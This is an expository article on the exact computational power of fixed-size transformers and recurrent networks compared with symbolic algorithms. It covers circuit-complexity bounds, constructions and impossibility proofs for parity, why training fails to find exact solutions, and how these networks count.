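# What fixed-size neural networks can compute exactly, compared with symbolic algorithms

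## Fixed-size networks and exact algorithms: what is being compared

A symbolic algorithm is a finite list of instructions for handling discrete symbols such as letters, digits or the edges of a graph. Schoolbook addition is one: add the digits in the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and move one column to the left. These few instructions give the right sum whether the numbers have three digits or three million. A neural network, by contrast, is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Its constants, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer, and they stay fixed after training.

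Computer scientists ask whether a neural network of fixed size can match an algorithm by computing exactly, which means giving the correct output on every input of every size. High average accuracy is not enough. A network that adds twenty-digit numbers correctly 999 times in a thousand is a useful approximate adder, but it does not compute addition exactly.

### Two kinds of network

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of $n$ symbols, or tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Then come the layers. In each layer every position $i$ computes a score $s_{i,j}$ for every position $j$, turns the $n$ scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a linear function of the vector at position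 $j$. This operation is attention, and the usual formula for the weights is the softmax:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(s_{i,k})}$$

A layer normally computes several such averages, one per attention head, and adds them to the vector already there. A small feed-forward network then applies the same arithmetic to each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time. After the last layer, a linear function of one of the vectors gives the yes-or-no answer. Theorists often study a simpler variant, hard attention, which copies from the single position with the highest score instead of averaging over many.

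A recurrent network reads the sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a state of $d$ numbers and updates it by the same rule at every step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $x_t$ is the symbol at that step. Its answer depends only on the final state.

"Fixed size" means that the weights, the number of layers and the width $d$ stay the same while the input length $n$ grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the same transformer can process a sequence of any length, much as one program can.

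Numerical precision, the number of bits $p$ in each stored number, is harder to hold constant. Real hardware uses 16 or 32 bits. But at any constant $p$, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, because each of the $n$ positions would get a weight of $1/n$, which eventually rounds to zero. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, attribute this argument to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Theorists therefore commonly let $p$ grow in proportion to $\log n$. If $p$ equals $\log_2 n$, twenty bits are enough for a million positions, and each doubling of the length adds only one bit. By convention, a fixed-size network has constant weights, depth and width, and nearly constant precision.

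A transformer has more vectors on a longer input, so its working memory grows, but its number of consecutive steps stays the same. A recurrent network takes more steps on a longer input, but its memory stays the same size. A symbolic algorithm can use more of both, and this difference explains most of the limits on fixed-size networks.

### Why the question concerns every input length

For inputs of bounded size, a fixed-size neural network can reproduce a symbolic algorithm's output exactly. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) prove this with two constructions in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*.

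One way for a network to compute a function exactly is to act as a lookup table. If the input consists of a fixed number of finite-precision numbers, there are only finitely many possible inputs. A network four layers deep can reserve a unit for each of them, which outputs one on that input and zero on all others. The network then multiplies each unit's output by the right answer for that input and adds up the results, which reproduces any function exactly. The network's size grows exponentially with the length of the input. For yes-or-no functions of $B$ bits, Kratsios and colleagues reduce it to roughly $5 \cdot 2^B$ non-zero weights. That is millions for 20 bits, and for 300 bits it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

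Kratsios and colleagues' other construction copies an algorithm. At a fixed input length, the algorithm's steps unroll into a circuit, a network of elementary operations (gates) that feed into one another. Each gate has a small exact replacement built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$. For bits $x$ and $y$, for example, AND is $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ and NOT is $1 - x$. Replacing every gate this way gives a network that computes the circuit's output exactly, with about as many units as the circuit has gates. A shortest-path algorithm on a graph becomes a network whose size grows as the cube of the graph's size. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that no reasoning task is beyond neural networks. This is true if each input length can have its own network. A longer input needs a larger circuit and hence a new, larger network, whereas the same algorithm works for all lengths.

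The universal approximation theorem says that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance, some sufficiently large network stays within that tolerance across the region. This is weaker than exact computation, though people often cite the theorem as proof that neural networks can do anything. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps between this guarantee and an exact algorithm. Rules on symbols jump abruptly, as when one carry changes every digit to its left, and symbolic tasks have no largest input. The jumps matter less than the paper suggests, because symbols are isolated points. On inputs of bounded length, if a network stays within 0.4 of the correct bit, rounding its output gives the exact answer. Rounding does not solve the problem of unbounded length, because the theorem supplies a different network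 for each region. The paper makes a stronger point when it separates average error from worst-case error, since a network can have a tiny average error over its training distribution and still be badly wrong on some rare input.

Strobl and colleagues argue against assuming a fixed maximum input length, even though no real input is infinitely long, because any fixed maximum turns every task into a finite list of cases and erases the distinction between easy tasks and hard ones. They add that the maximum in practical use keeps rising (it was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model) and that some theoretical limits already show up in experiments on strings of fifty symbols or fewer. Even with a maximum, a lookup table would be impractical, since it would need $2^{128{,}000}$ entries for inputs of 128,000 bits.

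Computers are finite too, but their limits are separate from those of the algorithms they run. A laptop has a fixed number of bits, and therefore a fixed number of possible states, so it cannot add numbers too long for its disk. The program for addition has a fixed length but no built-in limit on memory or time. The same program handles longer numbers on a bigger machine, and if it is well written, it stops with an error when memory runs out instead of returning a wrong sum. Extra memory does not extend a fixed-size network in this way, because the network's design determines how many numbers a recurrent state holds or how many layers a transformer runs through.

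### Representing a solution and finding it

A network can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it. A theorem may prove this without showing that the function is learnable, meaning that training on examples finds such a setting. Length generalization further requires the trained network to stay correct on inputs longer than any in its training data.

Strobl and colleagues treat expressivity as a prerequisite for the rest, as it must be, since training cannot find weights that do not exist. But expressivity does not guarantee that training will succeed. An existence proof may rely on weights so finely balanced that training never reaches them, so a training failure is weak evidence about expressivity. A network may also fit every training length by a shortcut that fails on inputs one symbol longer, so success at lengths up to 500 is weak evidence about length 5,000.

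Researchers use a few measures of difficulty to try to predict what training will find. One is average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random input that would change the output if flipped one at a time. For the AND of ten random bits it is about 0.02, because almost every input has several zeros, so flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Another measure is whether the task has a short program in C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting earlier positions. C-RASP programs can be translated into transformers, so a short program is a reason to expect that a transformer can solve the task at all input lengths.

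### The ceiling on recurrent networks

If the state of a recurrent network consists of $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, it has at most $2^{dp}$ possible values. The next state depends only on the present state and the incoming symbol, so the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, note that the link between neural networks and automata is as old as neural networks, citing work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts from 1943 and by Stephen Kleene from 1956.

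The limit follows from a counting argument. If a network receives more distinct input prefixes than it has states, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. It will then give both the same answer for any continuation, even where the correct answers differ. A state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has at most $2^{16{,}000}$ values. This is no practical limit for a task that only requires counting, because no real input is long enough to reach it. But repeating a string of random bits in reverse requires storing the whole string, so a network with this state cannot do it for all strings longer than 16,000 bits.

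This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks of fixed size are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm given enough memory and time. The network's memory is in the digits of the numbers it computes with. In base 4, the digit 1 represents a stored 0 and the digit 3 represents a stored 1, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become the fraction 0.313, which acts as a stack. Dividing the fraction by 4 and adding a new leading digit puts a bit on the stack, and multiplying by 4 and removing the leading digit takes one off. Two such stacks can replace the unlimited tape of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

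The construction therefore needs numbers of unlimited precision, because each stored bit takes two bits of precision. A 16-bit number can hold only eight stored bits, so at that precision the network is a finite automaton. Strobl and colleagues count this among the results that make recurrent networks look more powerful in theory than they are in practice.

### The ceiling on transformers

Transformers are limited mainly by the number of consecutive steps they can perform, so the natural measure for comparison is circuit depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth, a number of gates polynomial in $n$, and only AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

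A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each class concerns families with one circuit for each input length. Most results also require uniformity, meaning that a simple procedure must generate the circuit from the length. Without that condition, a family could solve an uncomputable problem, because the circuit for each length $n$ could have the yes-or-no answer for that length built in.

In a single pass, a transformer with constant depth and precision proportional to $\log n$ can compute only functions in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this result to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) and David Chiang (2025), among others. A transformer that writes out intermediate text and rereads it before answering (a chain of thought) can compute much more.

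A circuit of majority gates can add up the $n$ numbers in attention in constant depth, even though addition looks sequential. It does this by testing every possible value of the sum in parallel. Let each number have $p = c \log_2 n$ bits, with $c$ constant. The sum is then at most $n \cdot 2^p = n^{1+c}$, which is polynomial in $n$. For each possible value $k$, one gate tests whether the sum is at least $k$. A majority gate can do this if each bit worth $2^b$ is wired to it $2^b$ times and constant inputs shift its threshold from one half to $k$. The sum equals $k$ exactly when gate $k$ outputs 1 and gate $k+1$ outputs 0, and one or two more layers of AND and OR gates convert this to binary digits. Adding 1,000 ten-bit numbers this way takes about a million gates but only a few layers, and the number of layers stays the same for longer inputs.

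Softmax attention is a quotient of two such sums. The remaining operations (exponentials, products, the division and the feed-forward network) each act on a constant number of short numbers. Together these numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits, so they can take only polynomially many values, and a lookup table built from AND and OR gates can cover them all. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and so does a stack of a constant number of layers.

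With hard attention there is nothing to add up, and the upper bound drops to AC0. At constant precision, the bound depends on when the network rounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta list constant-precision transformers under AC0 as well, citing Chiang, Cholak and Pillay among others. But Chiang and colleagues assume that the network computes each average exactly and rounds only afterwards. Such a network can check whether an average of bits reaches one half, which is a majority vote and therefore beyond AC0. Strobl and colleagues list the timing of rounding among the choices that nobody has yet formalized properly.

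Chiang and colleagues prove that constant-precision encoders (transformers in which every position may attend to every other) can recognize only a proper subset of the languages in TC0. At constant precision the position encodings repeat after some period $M$, so the network cannot distinguish position 1 from position $M+1$. It therefore gives the same answer for $M$ zeros followed by $M$ ones as for the same string with its first zero and first one swapped.

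The TC0 result is only an upper bound. A fixed-size transformer cannot compute functions outside TC0 in a single pass, and it may be unable to compute some functions inside TC0 as well. Transformers are known to compute every function in TC0 only when their width can grow polynomially with the input length, which means their size is no longer fixed.

### The ladder of complexity classes

Above TC0 stands a series of larger classes. Each contains the one before it.

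| Class | What solves its problems | Strictly smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Yes |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Open |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$, with at most two inputs to a gate | Open |
| L | Ordinary programs with working memory proportional to $\log n$ | Open |
| P | Ordinary programs with running time polynomial in $n$ | Open |
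| NP | Ordinary programs that can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | |

The one proved gap at the bottom is between AC0 and TC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in 1984 that AC0 cannot compute majority or parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Most separations above TC0 are unproved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but unproved, and nobody has even ruled out that constant-depth threshold circuits solve every problem in NP. The known exceptions involve harder problems, such as the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs), which is outside uniform TC0.

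Many claims about what transformers cannot do are therefore conditional. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, no fixed-size transformer can solve any of the hardest tasks in NC1 in a single pass. Some of these tasks are easy for a finite automaton, but no finite automaton can compute majority, which is easy for a transformer. So if the conjecture holds, neither kind of network is stronger overall.

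Work on neural networks alone is unlikely to remove the condition. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) gives a short argument for this. A ReLU network can imitate a threshold gate with a constant number of units, so polynomial-size ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits of similar depth. A proof that some explicit yes-or-no function needs more than constant depth in such networks would therefore also prove a bound against TC0, which has been a central open problem for decades. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a similar obstacle for transformer encoders.

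A limit on networks that depends on TC0 differing from NC1 rests on a conjecture that experts believe but nobody has proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve logical satisfiability problems, had the same standing until Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% after the two companies each released a proof, on 23 November 2026, that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Whether P equals NP was still an open question when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about it on 28 November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

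## Parity: is the number of ones odd or even?

The exact algorithm for the parity of a string of zeros and ones needs one bit of memory. The bit starts at 0, flips at every 1 in the string and stays the same at every 0. If it ends as 1, the number of ones is odd. On the string 10110, which has three ones, the bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The algorithm is a finite automaton with two states that takes one step per symbol at any length.

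A recurrent network can carry out this algorithm with two ReLU units. If $h$ is the stored bit and $x$ the next symbol, the new state is

$$h' = \max(0,\, h+x) - 2\max(0,\, h+x-1)$$

The sum $h+x$ can be 0, 1 or 2, which the formula maps to 0, 1 and 0. Every number is a small integer, so no rounding error builds up, and the same weights give the right answer at every length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites experiments from 2020 in which recurrent networks learned parity through training and stayed correct on longer strings, although some newer recurrent designs cannot compute it. Parity is harder for a transformer, which must do the work of $n$ consecutive steps in a fixed number of layers.

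### AND/OR circuits and hard attention

A circuit with two layers shows why parity is hard to compute in parallel. Suppose each AND gate in the first layer checks some of the bits for particular values, and one OR gate combines the results. If an AND gate leaves out a bit, it accepts some string and also the same string with that bit flipped. One of the two is odd and the other even, so the circuit is wrong on one of them. Every AND gate must therefore check all $n$ bits, and so accepts exactly one string. Half of all strings are odd, so the circuit needs $2^{n-1}$ AND gates, which is 16 for five bits and more than 500 million for thirty.

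Extra layers reduce this number, but it still grows faster than any polynomial if the depth is constant. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this in 1984 by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1. The remaining gates depend on only a few free bits. A small AND of ORs can therefore be rewritten as a small OR of ANDs and merged with the neighbouring layer of the same type, which removes a layer. After a few rounds only two layers remain, and their gates each read a few bits. But fixing some bits of a parity function leaves the parity of the other bits, or its opposite, and a two-layer circuit for that needs gates that read every free bit. A small circuit of constant depth therefore cannot compute parity.

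Michael Hahn applied the same method to transformers in 2020 and proved that no transformer with hard attention and a constant number of layers computes parity. In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022), Hao, Angluin and Frank proved a more general result by counting how much information each position can hold. Before the first layer, a position holds its symbol, its own index and the length of the input, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. In each layer, each of the $H$ heads copies the contents of one position, so the information at a position grows by a factor of at most $H+1$. After two layers with three heads each, a position holds the original contents of at most 16 positions.

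The total therefore stays proportional to $\log n$, so lookup tables of polynomial size can again replace every function the network applies. Other gates compare all pairs of attention scores in parallel to find the highest. The whole transformer becomes an AC0 circuit, so it cannot compute parity. This holds even if the network can apply any function to the contents of a position.

The argument fails if a head averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. An average over an arbitrary subset of positions can take exponentially many values, so this count no longer shows that the values fit in $O(\log n)$ bits. Hao and colleagues point out that this variant of hard attention is not contained in AC0, because it can compute majority.

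### Exact solutions with soft attention

Ordinary soft attention also averages, so a single layer can measure the number of ones, $k$, through the average of the bits, $k/n$. The network must then determine whether $k$ is odd. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer network that does this by locating position $k$ in the string and checking whether that position is odd or even.

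The string begins with an extra start token at position 0, which counts towards $n$. Each position $i$ receives the numbers $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$ as its position code. The computation then has three steps:

1. A head in the first layer gives all positions equal weight, which yields $k/n$ and $1/n$ at every position.
2. The feed-forward network at position $i$ combines three ReLU units:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big]$$

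This equals $1/n$ at position $i=k$ and zero everywhere else.

3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the result of the even head from that of the odd head. Only position $k$ contributes, so the difference is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

For the string 10110, $n$ is 6 and $k$ is 3, so the network marks position 3, and the result is positive. When $n$ is even, the size of the difference is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $c=1$, the difference is 0.042 for this string, and the network gives "odd" a probability of 0.511. At $n=1{,}000$ the probability is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Every answer was correct, but the probability the network gave to the correct answer fell towards 0.5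 as the strings got longer.

Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vector's entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the division enlarges even a tiny difference to a fixed size, and the network can be arbitrarily confident at every length. In practice $\varepsilon$ is always positive, so the confidence still falls as strings get longer.

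Another objection to the position code $i/n$ is that it changes with the length of the input. Language models normally use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Most positions therefore have no access to $n$, so the model cannot use this code while it reads. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes the dependence on $n$ but needs a third layer. It first shows that averaging can produce any function $f(n)$ from a fixed position code. If position $i$ carries $i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1)$, the sum over all positions telescopes to $n f(n)$, and the average is $f(n)$.

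Their network obtains $\ln n$ this way and uses it to take a weighted average in which each one has weight 1 and each zero has weight $\alpha/n$, with $\alpha = 1/100$. The result is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha/k - \alpha/n}$$

From $\gamma$ the network computes a score for each position that is highest at position $k$. The last layer multiplies the scores by a large number, which puts nearly all the attention on position $k$, and then reads off $(-1)^k$. Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove that a large enough multiplier exists for each length, but they do not bound it, and their network does not work under causal masking. In 2025, Andy Yang and colleagues gave a two-layer network that works under causal masking, but it needs hard attention (which must average over ties, given the AC0 result) and layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$.

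*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) drops all these special assumptions with a four-layer network. The network uses ordinary softmax attention without layer normalization, and works with or without causal masking. Its position code does not depend on $n$ and grows only polynomially with the position. One layer averages the numbers $i^{10}$ with weights $i^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ again encodes the number of ones. The average is close to $n^{10}$ times a simple function of $\gamma$, so the information about $k$ is already multiplied by a large factor. The attention score of position $k$ then exceeds every other score by a margin of order $n^6$, and the output is within 0.1 of $+1$ or $-1$ on long strings.

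The argument works only if $k$ is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of $n$. The network therefore splits the string into an even number $M$ of interleaved strings and adds a 1 to each. It computes their parities in parallel with $M$ heads, then combines them. The added ones do not change the overall parity because $M$ is even.

The number of bits in the position code grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so this network meets the usual definition of fixed size. It is still far from practical, because $i^{10}$ at position 10,000 is $10^{40}$, too large for a standard 32-bit number.

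### Why one layer is not enough

All of these constructions have at least two layers, and until 2026 nobody had shown whether one layer could be enough. Kozachinskiy and colleagues then proved that it cannot. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is $n$ for parity because flipping any bit of any string changes the answer.

For majority on three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, since flipping one bit cannot change the majority. Each of the other six strings has two bits whose flip changes the answer, such as the two ones in 110. The average sensitivity is therefore $6 \cdot 2 / 8 = 1.5$. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general count. If $n = 2m+1$, then $2\binom{n}{m+1}$ strings have sensitivity $m+1$ and all others have sensitivity 0. For five bits, 20 strings have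 sensitivity 3, so the average is $60/32$. On long strings the average approaches $0.8\sqrt{n}$.

| Input length | Average sensitivity of parity | Average sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 25.3 |

The proof shows that a transformer with one layer behaves like majority in this respect. Its answer depends only on the attention averages at the last position. Suppose the last bit is fixed. The attention score of position $i$ then depends only on $i$, $n$ and the bit $x_i$, which has two possible values. Each term in the softmax is therefore some constant if $x_i = 0$ and another if $x_i = 1$, which makes it a linear function of $x_i$. Sums of such terms are linear functions of all the bits, so every number that a head produces has the form

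$$\frac{w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{n-1}x_{n-1}}{v_0 + v_1x_1 + \dots + v_{n-1}x_{n-1}}$$

The rest of the computation, a feed-forward network and a comparison of output scores, takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. One can write it as a formula with addition, multiplication, comparisons and auxiliary variables for the intermediate results. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem gives an equivalent formula without the auxiliary variables. This formula consists of a fixed number of conditions on the signs of polynomials in the input bits, and the degrees of the polynomials do not grow with $n$.

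Flipping a bit can change the network's answer only if it changes one of these signs. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of a polynomial of constant degree has average sensitivity at most $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. The network's answer depends on a constant number of such signs, so its average sensitivity has the same bound, up to a constant factor. Parity has average sensitivity $n$, which exceeds this bound once $n$ is large enough, so every one-layer transformer fails on some strings of each such length.

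The theorem holds even if the weights have unlimited precision and the position code depends on $n$ in any way. It does not give the length at which a particular network first fails, because the constants depend on the network's size, and a wide layer could be correct on short strings. The bound is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority by averaging the bits and comparing the result with one half, and majority has average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$.

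In a second layer, the scores depend on the first layer's results, and therefore on every bit at once. The terms in the softmax are then no longer linear in the bits, so the proof no longer works. Since two-layer solutions exist, two is the minimum. The theorem does not settle whether two or three layers would be enough without the special assumptions that the four-layer network avoids.

### Why training misses the solutions

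Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity. They used the same number of layers and heads and the same position code as in their exact solution, so they knew correct weights existed. Training did not find them with this setup or with many others.

Varying one weight in the exact solution shows why training has trouble finding it. This weight multiplies the measured $k/n$, and its correct value is 1. If it is 1.002, the network treats a string with 500 ones as if it had 501 and gives the wrong answer. As the weight changes, the error swings rapidly up and down. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, but the slope gives no useful direction unless the weight is already almost exactly right.

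Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is not special to one construction. They measure it by adding a random vector of length $\rho$ to the network's weights and computing the average squared change in the output over random strings. Their theorem concerns a transformer whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers and whose outputs are $+1$ or $-1$. For any $\rho$, however small, the change on long enough strings is at least about

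$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity this ratio is 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0 and so gives no information. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem poses no obstacle.

The cause is layer normalization. With weights of fixed size, a transformer can depend strongly on every bit only if the normalization amplifies small differences by dividing by very small numbers. Hahn and Rofin show that for parity the average squared amplification must grow at least like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which is about a sevenfold increase from length 100 to length 10,000. Such amplification requires vectors whose entries are almost equal. A small random change in the weights spreads the entries apart, and the amplification drops sharply.

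A network whose trained weights are close to a correct solution, but not exact, can therefore get every short string right and still fail on long ones. This would explain why transformers trained on parity do not generalize to longer strings, even though there are weights that would.

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on parity, majority, the first bit of the string and the mean of the bits. They used strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length, and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect rose steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose.

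In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, the error dropped suddenly, and the sensitivity to weight changes jumped at the same moment. Training can therefore find a solution to parity at this short length. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so these results don't show how often training succeeds.

Another of their experiments used random functions of ten bits. Transformers trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings learned functions less sensitive than the true ones, and those trained on the fewest strings learned the least sensitive functions.

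The theorem describes the error surface on very long strings, not the training process. It applies to encoders, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether transformers with causal masking behave the same way. Their bounds contain a constant that grows with the largest position vector, so the theorem does not cover the four-layer network, whose position code grows without limit.

Kövér and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying transformers with random weights. For $\varepsilon = 0$, they prove that, with probability 1, such a transformer has many strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length, and that the number of these strings grows at least polynomially if the network is wide enough for its depth. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute parity at every length with a fixed margin of confidence therefore have zero volume in weight space, and random initialization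 almost surely does not produce them. Majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, and they conjecture that the weights that compute it have positive volume.

Zero volume alone does not predict failure at ordinary lengths, since the same theorem covers the function that returns the first bit of the string, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. They have trouble with it on longer strings. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of ten-symbol strings, accuracy on 1,000-symbol strings was hardly better than chance. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed this, because the one relevant position then keeps its share of the attention. Hahn and Rofin conclude that the same scaling, at least in the input layer, does not help with parity, where every position matters.

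Parity becomes easier if the network writes out the running result after each symbol, because each new result then depends only on the previous one and the current symbol. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, networks trained this way remained robust to weight changes even at lengths of about 300. In related work, *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) proves length generalization for tasks in which each output depends on a small, fixed number of earlier symbols. The proof uses an idealized model of attention and further assumptions about the data.

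### A learned rule that runs for as many steps as needed

Hahn and Rofin speculate that the obstacle affects any trainable network that works in parallel with a bounded number of layers, and that it disappears when the number of steps grows with the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, describes a network whose number of steps does grow. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells with one cell for each input bit. The same small neural network computes every cell's next state from the cells nearby.

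For parity, the correct rule sets a cell's new state to 1 if exactly one of its own input bit and its left neighbour's state is 1. Even if all cells start in random states, the first is right after one step, the second after two, and the last after $n$. The network stops when a step changes nothing, so it takes $n+1$ steps. After every step it rounds each cell to the most likely symbol, which removes small numerical errors before they accumulate.

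Wei trained the network on strings of length 16 in about three seconds on a home computer. It has 41 weights according to one passage of the paper and 57 according to another. After training, it gave the correct running parity on every test string: 1,000 at each tested length up to 1,024, 100 of length 10,000, ten of length 100,000 and one of length one million. Testing only one string of the greatest length is less of a weakness than it seems. The rule has only a few possible inputs, because the cells hold discrete symbols and the neighbourhood is small, and if the network is right on each of those inputs, it is right on strings of every length.

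The number of steps explains the failure of transformers better than attention does. Wei attributes the failure to attention because it connects distant positions directly, but the exact constructions solve parity with that same kind of attention. On the longest string, Wei's network applied its rule 1,000,001 times, whereas a transformer has the same few layers for every input.

Training was also much easier than it is when a network sees only strings and their parities. Wei's network received random cell states and the correct next state of each cell, so the training data contained the algorithm's individual steps and the network did not have to discover them. The experiment shows that a small network can learn the step exactly and repeat it without error. Wei expects that training on complete runs alone might have to work backwards through the whole chain of steps, as it does for a recurrent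 network.

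## Counting how often a symbol occurs

To count the letter a in a string, an algorithm starts a counter at 0, adds 1 whenever it reads an a, and returns the total. Parity needs one bit of memory at every length, but a count for a string of length $n$ can take about $\log_2 n$ bits. This is very little memory, yet it grows with $n$, so no finite automaton can count without limit. An automaton with 1,000 states must end in the same state for at least two of the counts from 0 to 1,000, so it can't give the correct answer for both.

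### Counter machines and recurrent networks

A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more integers that it can raise or lower by 1 and compare with zero. One counter is enough to decide whether a string has more a's than b's. The machine adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and checks at the end whether the counter is positive. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that with two counters and unlimited time, such a machine can carry out any algorithm on suitably encoded input. The versions that resemble neural networks are much weaker. They take one step per symbol, and the symbol alone determines how each counter changes.

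In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav asked which recurrent networks can work as counters at ordinary precision. They found that it depends on the update rule. The LSTM, the most widely used recurrent network before transformers, updates each number in its memory by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If $f_t$ and $i_t$ equal 1 and $g_t$ is 1 or −1, the number goes up or down by exactly 1. The functions that produce these values never quite reach 1, but at ordinary precision they round to it. Recurrent networks with ReLU units can count in much the same way.

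The GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, replaces its old state with a weighted average of that state and a new value between −1 and 1. Its state therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the size of each step depends on the current state, so the GRU cannot keep adding the same amount. Weiss and her co-authors found that LSTMs do learn in training to use their memory as counters.

An LSTM can still count only up to a limit, because it stores the count as a number of fixed precision. The standard 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but adding 1 to that gives 16,777,216 again. In the standard 16-bit format, this happens at 2,048.

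### How attention counts

A transformer counts symbols by averaging with attention instead of keeping a running total. If each symbol is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, the average of the vectors gives each symbol's count divided by the length of the string. In the string a a b b a c c d a, for example, a is (1, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. An attention head that gives all nine positions equal weight returns (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and multiplying by 9 gives the counts of all four symbols, (4, 2, 2, 1).

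Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use this histogram to report how often the last symbol of a string occurs. The feed-forward network has one ReLU unit for each symbol $s$, which computes

$$\max\big(0,\; n\,u_s - B(1-q_s)\big)$$

Here $u_s$ is the fraction from the attention head, $q_s$ is 1 if $s$ is the last symbol and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is a large constant. In the example, the unit for a outputs 4 and the other three units output 0.

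The factor $n$ is a weight of the network, so this network works only for strings of nine symbols. To count in strings of different lengths, a transformer needs some information about position. Writing a string twice in a row doubles every count but leaves every average the same, so a transformer without position codes gives the same answer for both strings. A position code can supply the length, but the network must then multiply the average by the length, and both vary. A ReLU network of fixed size cannot do this exactly over an unlimited range, because its output consists of a fixed number of linear pieces.

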